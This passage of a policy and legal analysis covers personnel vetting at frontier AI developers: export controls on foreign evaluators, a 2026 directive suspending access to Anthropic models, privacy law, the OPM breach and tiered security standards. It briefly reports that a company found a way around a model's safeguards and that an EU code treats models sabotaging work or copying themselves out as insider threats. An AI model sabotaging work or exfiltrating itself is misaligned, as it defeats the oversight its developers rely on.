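The State Department adopted the contacts test in 2011, partly because its earlier approach had caused trouble abroad. Many commenters complained that sorting employees by nationality conflicted with their countries' human rights laws. One commenter wanted to keep a test based on nationality or birthplace, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia for passing defence secrets to China. The department replied in *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) that all three were naturalised American citizens, so the change would not have affected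 their cases, and that all three would have failed the contacts test. The point about citizenship is fair, but the department knew about the men's contacts because investigators had already exposed them, and a screening form might not have revealed them at the time.

If Jun worked for an eligible company abroad, his weekly calls to his parents would look like continuing contact with Chinese nationals. The State Department said it did not intend to deny access merely because of family contact that posed no risk of diversion, although a relative who worked for the Chinese government would call for closer scrutiny. Travel to China would not automatically disqualify him if he disclosed it fully. Daniel's monthly fee would be much harder to excuse. The test distinguishes sensibly between the two men, but Jun would still have more to explain than a colleague whose parents live in France.

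Just Security proposes section 126.18 as a model for American developers, who cannot use it to clear their own foreign staff because it applies only to organisations abroad. Even abroad, it would not cover most freelance evaluators, because contract workers qualify only if they work full-time, long-term and exclusively for the company, on its premises. Nationality also still matters under the section, since another paragraph exempts employees from the contacts screening if they hold only the citizenships of NATO or EU members or of a few other friendly countries.

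### When a test releases controlled information

Export rules were written for designs and documents whose contents somebody already knew, but a model may produce controlled information during an evaluation. Suppose a visa holder asks a model that does not refuse requests how to make equipment used to produce chemical weapons. If the answer contains unpublished information required to make a controlled item, the developer may have exported that information to her home country by letting her read it. In a cyber evaluation, the model might produce controlled source code.

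Published information is outside the EAR, so a model that repeats a textbook releases nothing controlled. But evaluators are testing whether the model can do more than that, and a developer has to apply for a licence before the release, when nobody knows the result. Just Security argues that outputs can be controlled, depending on the particular exchange, though this is a legal analysis and not a settled rule. It recommends that developers log the prompts and outputs of internal models, because a record of opened files would not show what a model had generated.

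Chinese nationals are the hardest case under both sets of rules. Exceptions in the EAR allow developers to release some controlled technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but no comparable exception covers China. Developers must apply for a separate licence for each Chinese national and keep that person away from the controlled work while the application is pending.

There is little point in applying for a license under the ITAR, because the Code of Federal Regulations (2022) lists China among the countries subject to a policy of denial, along with Iran, North Korea, Cuba and others. A developer often can't tell in advance which set of rules a model's answer will fall under, so it may have to exclude Chinese nationals from certain chemical, biological and nuclear evaluations altogether, though they could still use the same model for other work. The policy is just as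 strict for Iranians, but it affects more Chinese nationals because China is the largest source of elite AI researchers trained abroad.

Export-law restrictions would no longer apply to Jun once he received a green card, although his parents would be no safer from Chinese officials than before. Export law uses a person's legal status to determine where information is going, and was not designed to predict whether that person will betray anyone.

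### The Anthropic directive of June 2026

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive concerning Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its two most advanced models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company had to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate customers by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

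The apparent reason was concern about Fable's safeguards, not a disloyal employee. Fable was a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that Amazon had told the government it had found a way around them. Anthropic replied that the method revealed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials also feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government had never raised the matter.

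The directive was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds for it: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. The firm found no precedent for using these grounds to demand a licence for every foreign person in the world. BIS had also advised for years that remote use of software was not an export if the user received no technology or source code. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

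The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions in two steps. On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organisations and their foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). It did not mention Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards, so for four days Anthropic's foreign staff could use the less restricted Mythos 5 without a licence but still needed one for Fable 5. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

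The directive showed how a broad nationality rule can interrupt evaluators' safety work. Anthropic had relied on the UK's AI Security Institute, among others, to attack Fable's safeguards before release. A directive covering all foreign nationals would have included the institute's British testers, while the government was worried about those same safeguards.

As of December 2026, the Commerce Department does not appear to have published a general rule on foreign staff at AI developers. Its main new rule, issued on 16 November, concerns remote access to advanced chips. NPR's *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (2026) describes it as closing a loophole that let Chinese companies use data centres elsewhere to access chips they could not buy. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, the rule depends on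 where the customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters, not on the user's citizenship. The rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which had extended export controls to model weights but which the government never enforced. Cotton and Lee have introduced the GATE Act, a bill to limit access by people from adversarial countries, but it concerns the national laboratories, which Chinese nationals visited more than 5,000 times in the 2025 fiscal year.

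### What discrimination law forbids

A developer that excludes more people than export law requires may itself break the law. Two federal statutes matter most. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers with at least 15 employees from discriminating based on national origin, which includes birthplace and ancestry. The Immigration and Nationality Act forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating based on citizenship status in hiring and firing, but it protects only US citizens and nationals, refugees, people granted asylum, and permanent residents, except those who have not applied for citizenship within six months of becoming eligible.

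The two statutes protect the invented evaluators differently. Refusing to hire Leila because her family is Iranian, or Wen because she was born in China, would be national-origin discrimination. The immigration statute does not protect Jun, who is on a temporary visa, from citizenship-status discrimination. In *Espinoza v. Farah Manufacturing* (1973), the Supreme Court held that requiring American citizenship violates Title VII only if its purpose or effect is to discriminate by national origin. Excluding only visa holders from China would therefore be much riskier than excluding all visa holders. Even excluding all visa holders could lead to a lawsuit under Section 1981, an older civil rights law that some courts have applied to private employers that discriminate against non-citizens.

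Both statutes have narrow security exceptions. The immigration statute allows an employer to require citizenship in order to comply with a law, regulation, executive order or government contract. Title VII allows an employer to reject someone who has not met a national security requirement that applies to the post under a statute or executive order. A developer with a classified contract may be able to use these exceptions, but a developer cannot use them just because it has decided that Chinese employees are too risky.

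Export controls do not normally justify rejecting a candidate for being a foreign national. The US Bureau of Industry and Security says its rules neither prohibit nor regulate hiring foreign nationals. The rules may require a licence before a particular employee sees particular technology, which is a reason to restrict that employee's access until the licence arrives. Citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum can all receive controlled technology without a licence, so an employer has no export-control reason to prefer one of these groups to another.

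In April 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 in civil penalties to settle a Justice Department investigation. The department had found that the company combined its export-compliance checks with the separate process of confirming that new employees could legally work in the United States. As a result, the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport, which neither process required. An AI developer could easily make the same mistake by giving every new evaluator a single form about nationality. The department advises employers to keep the two processes separate, so that documents collected for export screening play no part in deciding whether someone may work.

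## Privacy law and the danger of the files

Even when a developer may lawfully ask an evaluator about her debts or foreign ties, other laws govern how it collects the answers, whether she can read them and how long it may keep them. Most of these laws rest on the idea that a person who sees her file can correct it. Counterintelligence specialists, who work to detect and thwart foreign spies, often prefer that she not see it. Either way, someone will hold a collection of private facts that a hostile intelligence service would find useful.

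### Notice, consent and a copy

The main federal statute is the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA). It applies when an employer obtains a report on somebody's finances, character, reputation or way of life from a consumer reporting agency, a business that compiles such reports. California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) also matters because most frontier developers have their headquarters there, according to Just Security. The table shows what each law adds at each stage of an ordinary hiring check.

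| Stage | Federal law (FCRA) | California law (ICRAA) |
|---|---|---|
| Before ordering a report | Written notice in a separate document; the applicant's written permission | The same, plus the agency's name and the nature and scope of the inquiry |
| When the report arrives | No automatic copy | A copy within three business days, if she ticked a box asking for one |
| Before refusing her because of it | A copy of the report and a summary of her rights | No further step |
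| After refusing her | The agency's name, and notice that she can get a free copy and dispute it | The agency's name and address |
| If she disputes it | The agency must investigate free of charge, usually within 30 days | Much the same |
| If the employer breaks the rules | $100 to $1,000 for a wilful violation, or her actual losses | Her actual losses or $10,000, whichever is greater, outside class actions |

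Suppose an agency mistakenly attributes another woman's fraud conviction to Irena, the invented evaluator whose brother works in a foreign ministry. The developer must send her the report before it turns her down, so she has a chance to point out the mistake. But the FCRA sets no waiting period, and many employers allow only about five working days. The agency may take a month to investigate, and the developer has no duty to hold the job open, so Irena could lose it even if the agency corrects the report.

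The federal protections also have gaps that matter for evaluators. Several federal district courts have held that the FCRA's employment provisions do not protect independent contractors, so a freelance red teamer may have no right to an advance copy. Agencies generally may not report negative information more than seven years old, apart from convictions, but that limit does not apply to jobs paying $75,000 or more, which would include most positions at a frontier developer. California has no salary exception and extends the seven-year limit to convictions.

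A developer that does its own research instead of using an agency mostly avoids the FCRA. In California it must still give the applicant copies of certain public records it finds, such as court judgments, unless she has waived that right. The California Consumer Privacy Act also lets applicants ask larger companies what personal information they hold. The FCRA can cover a vendor's report even if the vendor calls it intelligence, because coverage depends on what the report contains and what people use it for or expect to use it for. This presumably explains Strider's disclaimer about the act.

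### European and British rules

American law mostly regulates how employers vet applicants, while the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires an employer to first justify collecting the information at all. An applicant's consent is rarely enough, because she may fear losing the job if she refuses. The employer usually has to rely on a "legitimate interest", such as protecting its secrets. It must then show that the check is proportionate, meaning that the check is necessary for that interest and that the applicant's own interests do not outweigh it. If a developer could protect the same secret by withholding one folder from her, it would struggle to justify reading a year of her bank statements.

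The GDPR gives extra protection to facts that reveal ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or health, and a list of relatives abroad may reveal several of these. It also allows criminal-record data to be processed only under official control or under a specific EU or national law. A company in Paris or Berlin therefore cannot buy the criminal-record reports that are routine in the United States, unless national law allows it.

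Britain kept most of these rules after leaving the EU. Any British employer can ask an applicant for a basic criminal-record certificate, which shows only unspent convictions. Employers can request fuller certificates only for jobs listed in legislation, such as work with children, and testing AI models does not appear to be among them. An employer commits an offence if it makes an applicant use her data-protection rights to obtain her police record and hand it over.

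EU and British law now differ on automated decisions. The GDPR forbids fully automated decisions with serious effects unless they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By the same reasoning, a vendor's "foreign influence" score might count as the decision if a recruiter always followed it. Britain relaxed its rule in February 2026, and employers there may now automate more decisions if they tell the person, let her respond and have a human reconsider when she asks. The stricter rule still applies in Britain to decisions that use sensitive data such as ethnic origin.

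Both systems entitle her to a copy of her data, normally within a month, and both usually require the employer to tell her if it collected information about her from someone else. Their exceptions for national security differ. British law lets any organisation, including a private company, withhold data where national security requires it. A minister can certify that it does, and she can challenge the certificate before a tribunal. In the EU, each member state decides by legislation how far to restrict these rights, and a developer cannot create its own exception just because its work seems important.

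### The conflict over secrecy

A counterintelligence assessment is a judgment about whether a foreign service has, or could gain, a hold over someone. In *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, Lyons (2026) argued that employers should not share such an assessment with the candidate, and that ICRAA therefore effectively prevents companies from making one. Tom Lyons worked at the CIA and later co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies and universities resist economic espionage. He told the senators in April that a technology company cannot know whether a new employee draws a second salary from a programme tied to the Chinese military.

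Lyons did not explain why the candidate should not see the assessment, but the most likely reason is that it could warn an agent. If Irena were working for a foreign service and read that an investigator had linked her consultancy to a ministry, the service would learn which part of her cover had failed and could fix it for the next applicant. The assessment might also expose an informant.

However, an innocent Irena cannot correct an assessment she has never seen. Perhaps the database confused two consultancies with similar names, or the ministry was a client for only one month before she arrived. The same mistake could count against her at every employer that buys the data. In the invented company of 5,000, keeping every flagged person's assessment secret would avoid warning four agents but leave about 250 harmless people unable to challenge theirs.

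The danger of a warning also depends on whether the person already has access. An employee who learns that she is under suspicion could delete evidence, copy more files or flee the country, whereas an applicant can take nothing from the developer. American law partly reflects this difference. ICRAA's requirements for advance notice and permission do not apply when an employer orders a report because it suspects the person of wrongdoing. The FCRA has a similar exception for outside investigations of suspected misconduct at work. If the employer then takes action against the employee, it must give her a summary of the findings, but it can withhold the names of the sources.

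So Lyons overstates the obstacle. ICRAA permits counterintelligence checks, and it allows a company to quietly investigate an employee it suspects. But it makes secret checks hard to run on people whom nobody has particular reason to suspect, and Lyons wants companies to be able to run those.

The developer can often ask about a fact without revealing how it learned of it. It can ask Irena who paid her last year and let her produce the contract, without naming the database or informant that prompted the question. An agent would still learn that the subject interests somebody, but she would learn that from a refusal too. This is harder when only one person could have revealed the fact, because even asking about it would identify the source.

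### Proposals for the secret part

Under Just Security's proposal for government recommendations, Irena would agree to the check, an agency would search its records, and the developer would receive only an answer such as "no objection" or "do not grant this access", so it would hold no secret to disclose or lose. This protects the source but does not help Irena answer a false allegation. It could even weaken her position, because a free recommendation from a government agency is probably not a consumer report, in which case the FCRA's rights to obtain a copy and dispute its contents would not apply.

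The federal Privacy Act lets only citizens and permanent residents request government records about themselves, with exceptions for classified material and confidential sources. Jun, the hypothetical evaluator from China on a temporary visa, would generally have no right under it. A developer would also find it very hard to overrule the recommendation, because its managers would not know the reasons for it and would take the blame if the person turned out to be a spy.

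In 1953 the Navy withdrew the clearance of William Greene, an engineer and senior manager at a defence contractor, partly because of statements by informants, and he lost his job as a result. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), the Supreme Court held that neither Congress nor the president had authorised a procedure that took away a man's livelihood without letting him question such informants. President Eisenhower responded in 1960 with an order giving contractors' employees a statement of reasons and a chance to reply, with exceptions for protected sources. Those rights apply to decisions about access to classified information, so they might not cover an informal recommendation about a private AI job.

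Another proposal is for Congress to override the state laws. Lyons wants federal law to displace ICRAA and let technology companies check employees for foreign ownership, control or influence, a test that officials usually apply to companies. Just Security would displace only the procedural rules that get in the way, and only for defined sensitive AI roles.

Neither version would achieve secrecy by itself, because the FCRA is a federal law and would still apply. An employer would still have to give a candidate a copy of an agency's report before rejecting her because of it. Congress would also have to amend the FCRA, which already contains a possible model. When a federal agency is the employer, its head can delay notice and disclosure during a national security investigation after making written findings that, for example, telling the person would endanger somebody or seriously damage the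 inquiry. Once the reason for secrecy ends, the agency must provide the report with classified parts removed. If Congress extended this power to private companies, which now lack it, without requiring an outsider to approve each delay, an employer could decide for itself when its evidence was too sensitive to challenge.

That outsider could be an independent reviewer, who reads the secret material and tests it on the person's behalf. British courts use a version of this. The Home Office withdrew the security clearance of Kashif Tariq, an immigration officer, after police arrested his brother and cousin in 2006 during an investigation into a suspected plot to bomb airliners. Nobody suggested that Tariq had taken part, and he claimed discrimination. The government wanted to defend itself partly with evidence he could not see. The UK Supreme Court allowed this in 2011, with a security-cleared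 lawyer, called a special advocate, representing his interests in the closed hearings. Special advocates normally cannot discuss the secret material with the people they represent, so they may not learn an innocent explanation that only those people could give.

Independent review is still the best of these options, and it could be combined with the first. A government agency could keep the source secret while a reviewer outside the agency checked that the record concerned the right person, that the evidence was recent and that officials had told that person as much as they safely could. This would be slow and expensive, and practical only for a small number of posts. Developers could not set it up alone because they cannot clear anyone to read intelligence files.

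### What NSPM-11 offers

The government's offer of help appears in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum is public except for a classified annex, and most of it concerns the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. One paragraph gives the secretaries of war and energy, the director of national intelligence and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) 120 days to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The partnerships "may include" assistance with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence, joint red-team exercises, security research and better protection for data centres.

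The wording does not require anyone to conduct vetting. An agency could meet the deadline by sharing threat intelligence alone, and a company can decline to take part. The public text does not specify which records an agency would search, who would see the result or how an evaluator could contest it, though the annex may contain more detail. The text also makes the work depend on available funds, creates no right enforceable in court, and requires agencies to act within existing law, so it does not displace the FCRA or ICRAA.

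President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, so the 120 days ended on 3 October. As of December 2026, no agency appears to have announced that it has begun helping AI companies vet their staff. The memorandum has the NSA do its part through its AI Security Center, which has since been renamed. In November the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page offered industry partnerships, threat information and advice on good practice, but did not mention vetting. Agencies may have begun helping quietly, since they would have little reason to advertise which companies they were checking.

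The government's other plans have different priorities. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reported in July that the White House had set up no dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, although it had recently given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific duties to protect quantum computing research. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, told a congressional hearing that the country's work against foreign spies had "lagged way behind". In October Scott Kupor, vice chair of the president's new Super Intelligence Force, discussed testing, outside security audits and notifying the government of problems, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. Kupor also runs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal agency that suffered the best-known theft of vetting files.

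### The theft from the Office of Personnel Management

A vetting file contains much of what a foreign service's recruiter would otherwise have to research. A service that obtained Irena's file would learn about her debt, her brother's job and the paid post she left off a form. It could use the debt to decide what to offer her, and use the omission to threaten her. It could also study many files together to learn which facts lead a developer to refuse people, and then choose candidates whose histories don't include those facts.

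OPM held files like this on most people who had sought an American security clearance. Applicants fill in a long questionnaire, Standard Form 86, on which they list past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, foreign travel, debts, arrests, drug use and some mental health treatment. Investigators then add notes from interviews with applicants and people who know them.

In June 2015 OPM disclosed that intruders had stolen personnel records of about 4.2 million current and former federal employees. In July it announced a second, more serious theft, of background-investigation records. Its official figures were:

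| What the intruders took | People affected |
|---|---|
| Background records of people who had applied for an investigation | 19.7 million |
| Records of others, mostly applicants' spouses or partners | 1.8 million |
| Fingerprints (included in the figures above) | About 5.6 million |

OPM first estimated that 1.1 million fingerprints had been stolen, then raised the estimate in September. It warned that anyone it had investigated since 2000 was very likely to be affected. Some of the stolen records included interview findings, and some included the usernames and passwords applicants had used to fill in the form.

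According to a 2016 report by the House oversight committee's Republican majority, an intruder entered OPM's network in May 2014 using the credentials of an employee at KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background investigations for the agency. OPM was already watching another intruder, whom it expelled later that month without noticing the new one. The new intruder removed the background files in July and August, and OPM did not find the intrusion until April 2015. The majority concluded that basic measures, including a second proof of identity at login, could have prevented the theft or greatly reduced it.

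American officials blamed China, which denied responsibility and later said it had arrested criminal hackers. No public court case appears to show that a foreign intelligence service used the files to recruit a particular American. But the Washington Post reported in September 2015 that the CIA had withdrawn officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution. The CIA did its own vetting, so a Chinese analyst could compare the stolen State Department records with a list of embassy staff and suspect that anyone missing from the records worked for the CIA.

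Congress later required at least ten years of free identity protection for the victims. That may help a victim if a criminal opens a bank account in her name, but a foreign service that has her file will still know where her parents live. She also cannot change her fingerprints the way she could change a stolen password.

### What an AI project should keep

A developer would have far fewer files than OPM, but they would describe people whom a foreign intelligence service already wants to reach. The simplest protection is to collect less. OPM lost data on 1.8 million people who had not applied for anything. A developer can avoid some of that exposure by asking whether an applicant has close relatives who work for a foreign government before asking for the relatives' names and addresses. If a government agency needs those details for a search, the applicant can send them to the agency directly.

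Once the developer has made a decision, it should normally keep a record of that decision and discard the evidence. Irena's working record could list the access she received, any conditions, who approved it and when it is due for review. Her manager needs to know that she is not allowed to work on a certain project, but not that her mother was ill. A reviewer can read the bank statements in her presence and hand them back.

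There are good reasons not to destroy everything at once. Irena may need the evidence for an appeal, and the developer may need it if she sues. California requires employers to keep applications and personnel records for at least four years, which may cover parts of a vetting file. No employer may destroy evidence once it expects a lawsuit. Deleting old answers also makes it harder to notice, five years later, that she has stopped listing a foreign contact. A reasonable compromise is to seal whatever the law or a pending review requires the developer to keep, and let two named people open it together for a recorded reason.

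The sealed files should be kept off the project's working systems. Otherwise an intruder who came for model weights, or an insider with broad permissions, could find a list of the engineers most open to pressure. Internal AI assistants should not have access to the files either, because a tool like the one Alfozan allegedly questioned at OpenAI could reveal just as much about colleagues if it could search personnel files. The screening vendor's contract should limit what the vendor keeps and which of its staff can log in, given how the intruder entered OPM.

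The developer should also set a deletion date for each file when creating it. The date should apply to the vendor's copy and the backups, because a thief could steal any copy that remains. Anyone who wants to keep a file past its date should have to give a written reason. The GDPR forbids keeping personal data longer than its purpose requires, but it sets no fixed period for vetting files.

If a file leaks, the people in it need to know quickly. Under the GDPR, an employer normally has 72 hours to tell the regulator, and must tell the people affected without undue delay if the risk to them is high. California now generally gives companies 30 days to notify people. Its law covers only listed kinds of data, such as Social Security numbers, bank details and medical information, so it might not cover a stolen note about Irena's brother.

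The developer should warn her regardless, and tell her exactly which facts the thief has, because a stranger who mentions her debt or her brother may have learned about them from the stolen file. Her brother and her referees may need a warning too. OPM announced the loss of the background files in July 2015 but did not start sending letters to those affected until the end of September, so a recruiter could have reached some of them first.

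## Matching the depth of the check to the access

Proportionate vetting bases the depth of a check on the harm a person's access would allow, regardless of rank or employer. A contractor who can copy model weights therefore gets a deeper check than a vice president who cannot. A developer that instead examined everyone's debts, relatives and travel would build a smaller version of the archive that intruders stole from OPM.

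This also reduces the number of false alarms. If only 100 of the invented company's 5,000 people took the check that wrongly flags 5% of harmless people, it would wrongly flag about five people instead of 250, and the developer could investigate each one properly. The developer would learn less about everyone else, but an agent among them who wanted the weights would have to move into one of the 100 posts and face the deeper check.

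The US government grades its national security posts by the damage their holders could do. It calls a post "noncritical-sensitive" if the holder could do significant or serious damage to national security, "critical-sensitive" if the damage could be exceptionally grave, and "special-sensitive" if it could be inestimable. The more sensitive posts require deeper investigations.

### Three tiers for AI developers

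Just Security proposes a similar system for AI companies, with three tiers. Most staff would only have their citizenship or immigration status confirmed and their names checked against government lists. People who query unreleased models, or who run cyber, chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear evaluations, would also have their contacts with certain countries reviewed. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting and an assessment adapted from SEAD 4.

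The proposal concerns foreign employees who might see export-controlled information. A developer worried about espionage would have to apply the tiers to citizens too. Otherwise, it would never ask Daniel, the invented American evaluator, about his monthly fee from a Chinese state laboratory. It would also need to add an in-person identity check to the bottom tier, because a North Korean worker using a stolen American identity could pass a status and list check.

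### A cleaner, an administrator, a red teamer and a chief executive

Job titles can be a poor guide to what people could do. The four people here are invented.

Colin cleans a developer's offices at night for an outside firm. He has no account on the developer's network, so he would be in the bottom vetting tier if tiers were based on computer permissions. But he spends hours alone in rooms where people discuss unreleased models, and could leave a recorder in one, as Alfozan allegedly did at OpenAI. The developer could investigate Colin as thoroughly as an engineer who handles weights. Having him clean those rooms during the day with an employee present would be cheaper and less intrusive, and the bottom tier would then be enough.

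Ruth, a systems administrator, never tests models and has no reason to open the weights, but she can grant permissions, including to herself, and may be able to delete the record afterwards. She belongs in the top tier because the developer has to consider the access she could obtain as well as what she already has. CERT found that administrators were not the biggest threat, but that finding concerns how often they steal, and the tiers are based on how much harm one of them could do.

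Tomas has a three-week contract to test whether an unreleased model will help with a cyberattack. He belongs in the middle tier, because a short contract does not limit what he can learn about the model's weaknesses. He works on a copy with its refusals removed, so it is unclear whether "disable a model's safeguards" describes his access. An engineer who could remove the refusals from the version customers use could do far more harm than Tomas, so it seems sensible to reserve the top tier for people who can change more than their own test copy.

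The middle tier could still miss something important about a tester like Tomas. Irena, the invented evaluator who left a paid foreign post off her form, would also be in this tier. If a reviewer had only asked about her contacts, she might have given the same false answer, and the reviewer would have had no bank statements to check it against.

Helen, the chief executive, may never log in to a system that holds model weights, but she could order an employee to copy them, overrule the security team, or approve a deal that gives a foreign investor access. That puts her in the top tier. Nobody who works for her is well placed to refuse her, so the board would have to commission her check from an outside firm and receive the results itself. The board could also follow a suggestion in RAND (2024), a study of how to protect model weights, and tell employees how to report to an outside body, such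 as the FBI, when they suspect illegitimate access involving a senior official.

### What RAND asks at each level

RAND defines five security levels by the strongest attacker a system could probably resist. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main measures concerning people |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new employees |
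| SL2 | Professional hackers making moderate or untargeted attempts | Regular training for everyone; practice phishing attacks; monitoring software on devices that connect to the network |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Background checks for all employees; "extensive screening" every six months for those with access to weights or sensitive systems; training in how to recognise and report an approach |
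| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups | A two-tier insider programme; occasional integrity tests; vetting of investors and others with influence |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Physical protection and counterintelligence support for senior officials and people with sensitive access; nobody works alone with the system that holds the weights |

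A company could meet SL2 without running any background checks. RAND leaves insiders out of the threats that SL2 is meant to stop, although it calls them one of the biggest risks to a company at that level.

Screening at SL3 happens every six months, whereas Britain formally reviews even Developed Vetting only after seven years. But RAND doesn't define "extensive screening", so a company might repeat a full investigation twice a year or just ask people to update a form. Full investigations would add new bank statements and interview notes to the company's files every six months.

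At SL4, the insider programme has two tiers. The first covers everyone who can reach the company's internal network or code, and follows the policy the US government requires for organisations handling classified information. The stricter tier covers people with direct access to the weights and follows the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for people who work with nuclear weapons. This tier would include some monitoring of employees and, if possible, help from counterintelligence agencies. RAND says that it is unclear how well integrity tests predict misconduct, but that some have been shown to deter it.

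At SL5, RAND recommends security guards and counterintelligence support so that people with sensitive access are less likely to be threatened or extorted, but it adds no deeper background check. These protections could help a loyal employee whom no background check would identify as a risk, though guards in California would not protect his parents abroad.

RAND based the levels on interviews with 32 experts and does not present them as a complete standard or a compliance regime. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed more about the higher levels, particularly about measures that would damage productivity or workplace culture. Some insisted that weights could not be secure unless access was cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. A limit that low would make the most expensive checks affordable.

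Lisa Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort to help AI developers reach SL5. In May 2025, she estimated in *Security* that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 or moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4 (Thiergart, 2025). This was her impression, not the result of an audit. If she was right, most were only approaching the first level at which RAND asks for background checks, though a company may run such checks without meeting the level's other requirements.

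The 2024 levels concern only the weights. A later RAND report extends them to "algorithmic insights", such as knowledge of how to train a better model. These are harder to confine to a guarded server because they exist in documents, conversations and people's memories. A researcher who knows how her company trained its next model should probably be at least in Just Security's middle tier, even if she never runs an evaluation and can't copy the model's weights or switch off its safeguards.

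### The SL5 Task Force's draft standard

The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. Its preliminary draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026), assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft sorts people into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, by their access to critical infrastructure and to "covered models", the models a company decides need SL5 protection. At SenL-1 the company runs baseline checks. At SenL-4 and SenL-5 it interviews the person and their referees and verifies what they say. Monitoring and the person's obligations increase with the level. The obligations range from an ordinary non-disclosure agreement to restrictions that continue after the person leaves. Thiergart and colleagues leave the detailed definitions and procedures to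 a separate document.

Only people at SenL-5 could enter unescorted the areas where a company stores or processes protected information, and they would have to work in pairs. Colin could therefore clean those areas only with an escort or after the deepest check, whatever his computer permissions.

Thiergart and colleagues say the system comes as close to government clearances as private vetting feasibly can, but leave open whether that can be good enough. The main difficulty is presumably that companies cannot search intelligence records. Ordinary government clearances may not solve the problem either, because Thiergart considers the American process too slow for AI companies and notes that many of their technical staff are not US citizens. The task force is therefore also working on a formal partnership in which government agencies would investigate people and decide on their access. This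 would give stronger assurance but might require new legal powers.

Security chiefs from several AI companies contributed to the draft, including Dane Stuckey of OpenAI and Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer. According to the acknowledgments, being listed does not imply endorsement. The draft is still a proposal, and no company has to follow it.

Other experts have made similar proposals, although they may not consider vetting the most urgent problem. *AI Security Priorities* recommends "personnel vetting adapted for access to sensitive AI capabilities", but vetting does not appear by name among the ten areas its experts rated most important. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage first.

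### Promises and legal duties

The EU's AI Act is binding, while its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* explains that companies that don't sign the code must still demonstrate compliance by other means. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed in 2025, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined.

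Appendix 4.4 of that chapter commits signatories to protect themselves against insider threats, including models that sabotage work or copy themselves out of the company. Its measures include background checks on employees and contractors who have, or might reasonably obtain, read or write access to the weights of unreleased models or to the systems that manage that access. A signatory may substitute another measure that achieves the same objective.

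This wording covers Ruth, because she could give herself access, and would cover a contractor in her position. It probably does not cover Tomas, who can send requests to an unreleased model but cannot read its weights. Under the code, the company also decides what the check includes, so either a search of criminal records or a full financial investigation might qualify.

American state laws require less. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require frontier developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Companies must follow their own plans, but neither law sets a minimum standard for the plans. A company that promised yearly vetting would therefore be bound to do it, while a competitor with a vaguer plan could avoid that duty.

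Developers have also made promises with no legal force. In July 2023, Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and three other companies promised the White House that they would limit access to unreleased model weights to people whose jobs required it and set up programmes to detect insider threats. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, xAI and other companies promised to invest in insider-threat safeguards. Neither set of commitments mentions background checks.

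### What developers and government institutes disclose

The Financial Times report of tighter screening at Google and OpenAI dates from June 2024, so it is not evidence of what either company does now.

Some developers, including Anthropic, admit they cannot yet defend against the most capable insiders. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, quoted in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, places "sophisticated insiders" outside the scope of ASL-3, one of its security standards. This concerns Anthropic's security as a whole, so it does not show how the company vets people.

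OpenAI's Preparedness Framework says that safeguards must withstand malicious actors both inside and outside the company. The company's job notices say that it runs background checks in accordance with applicable law. These statements are too general to show whether an engineer who handles model weights faces a deeper check than a salesperson.

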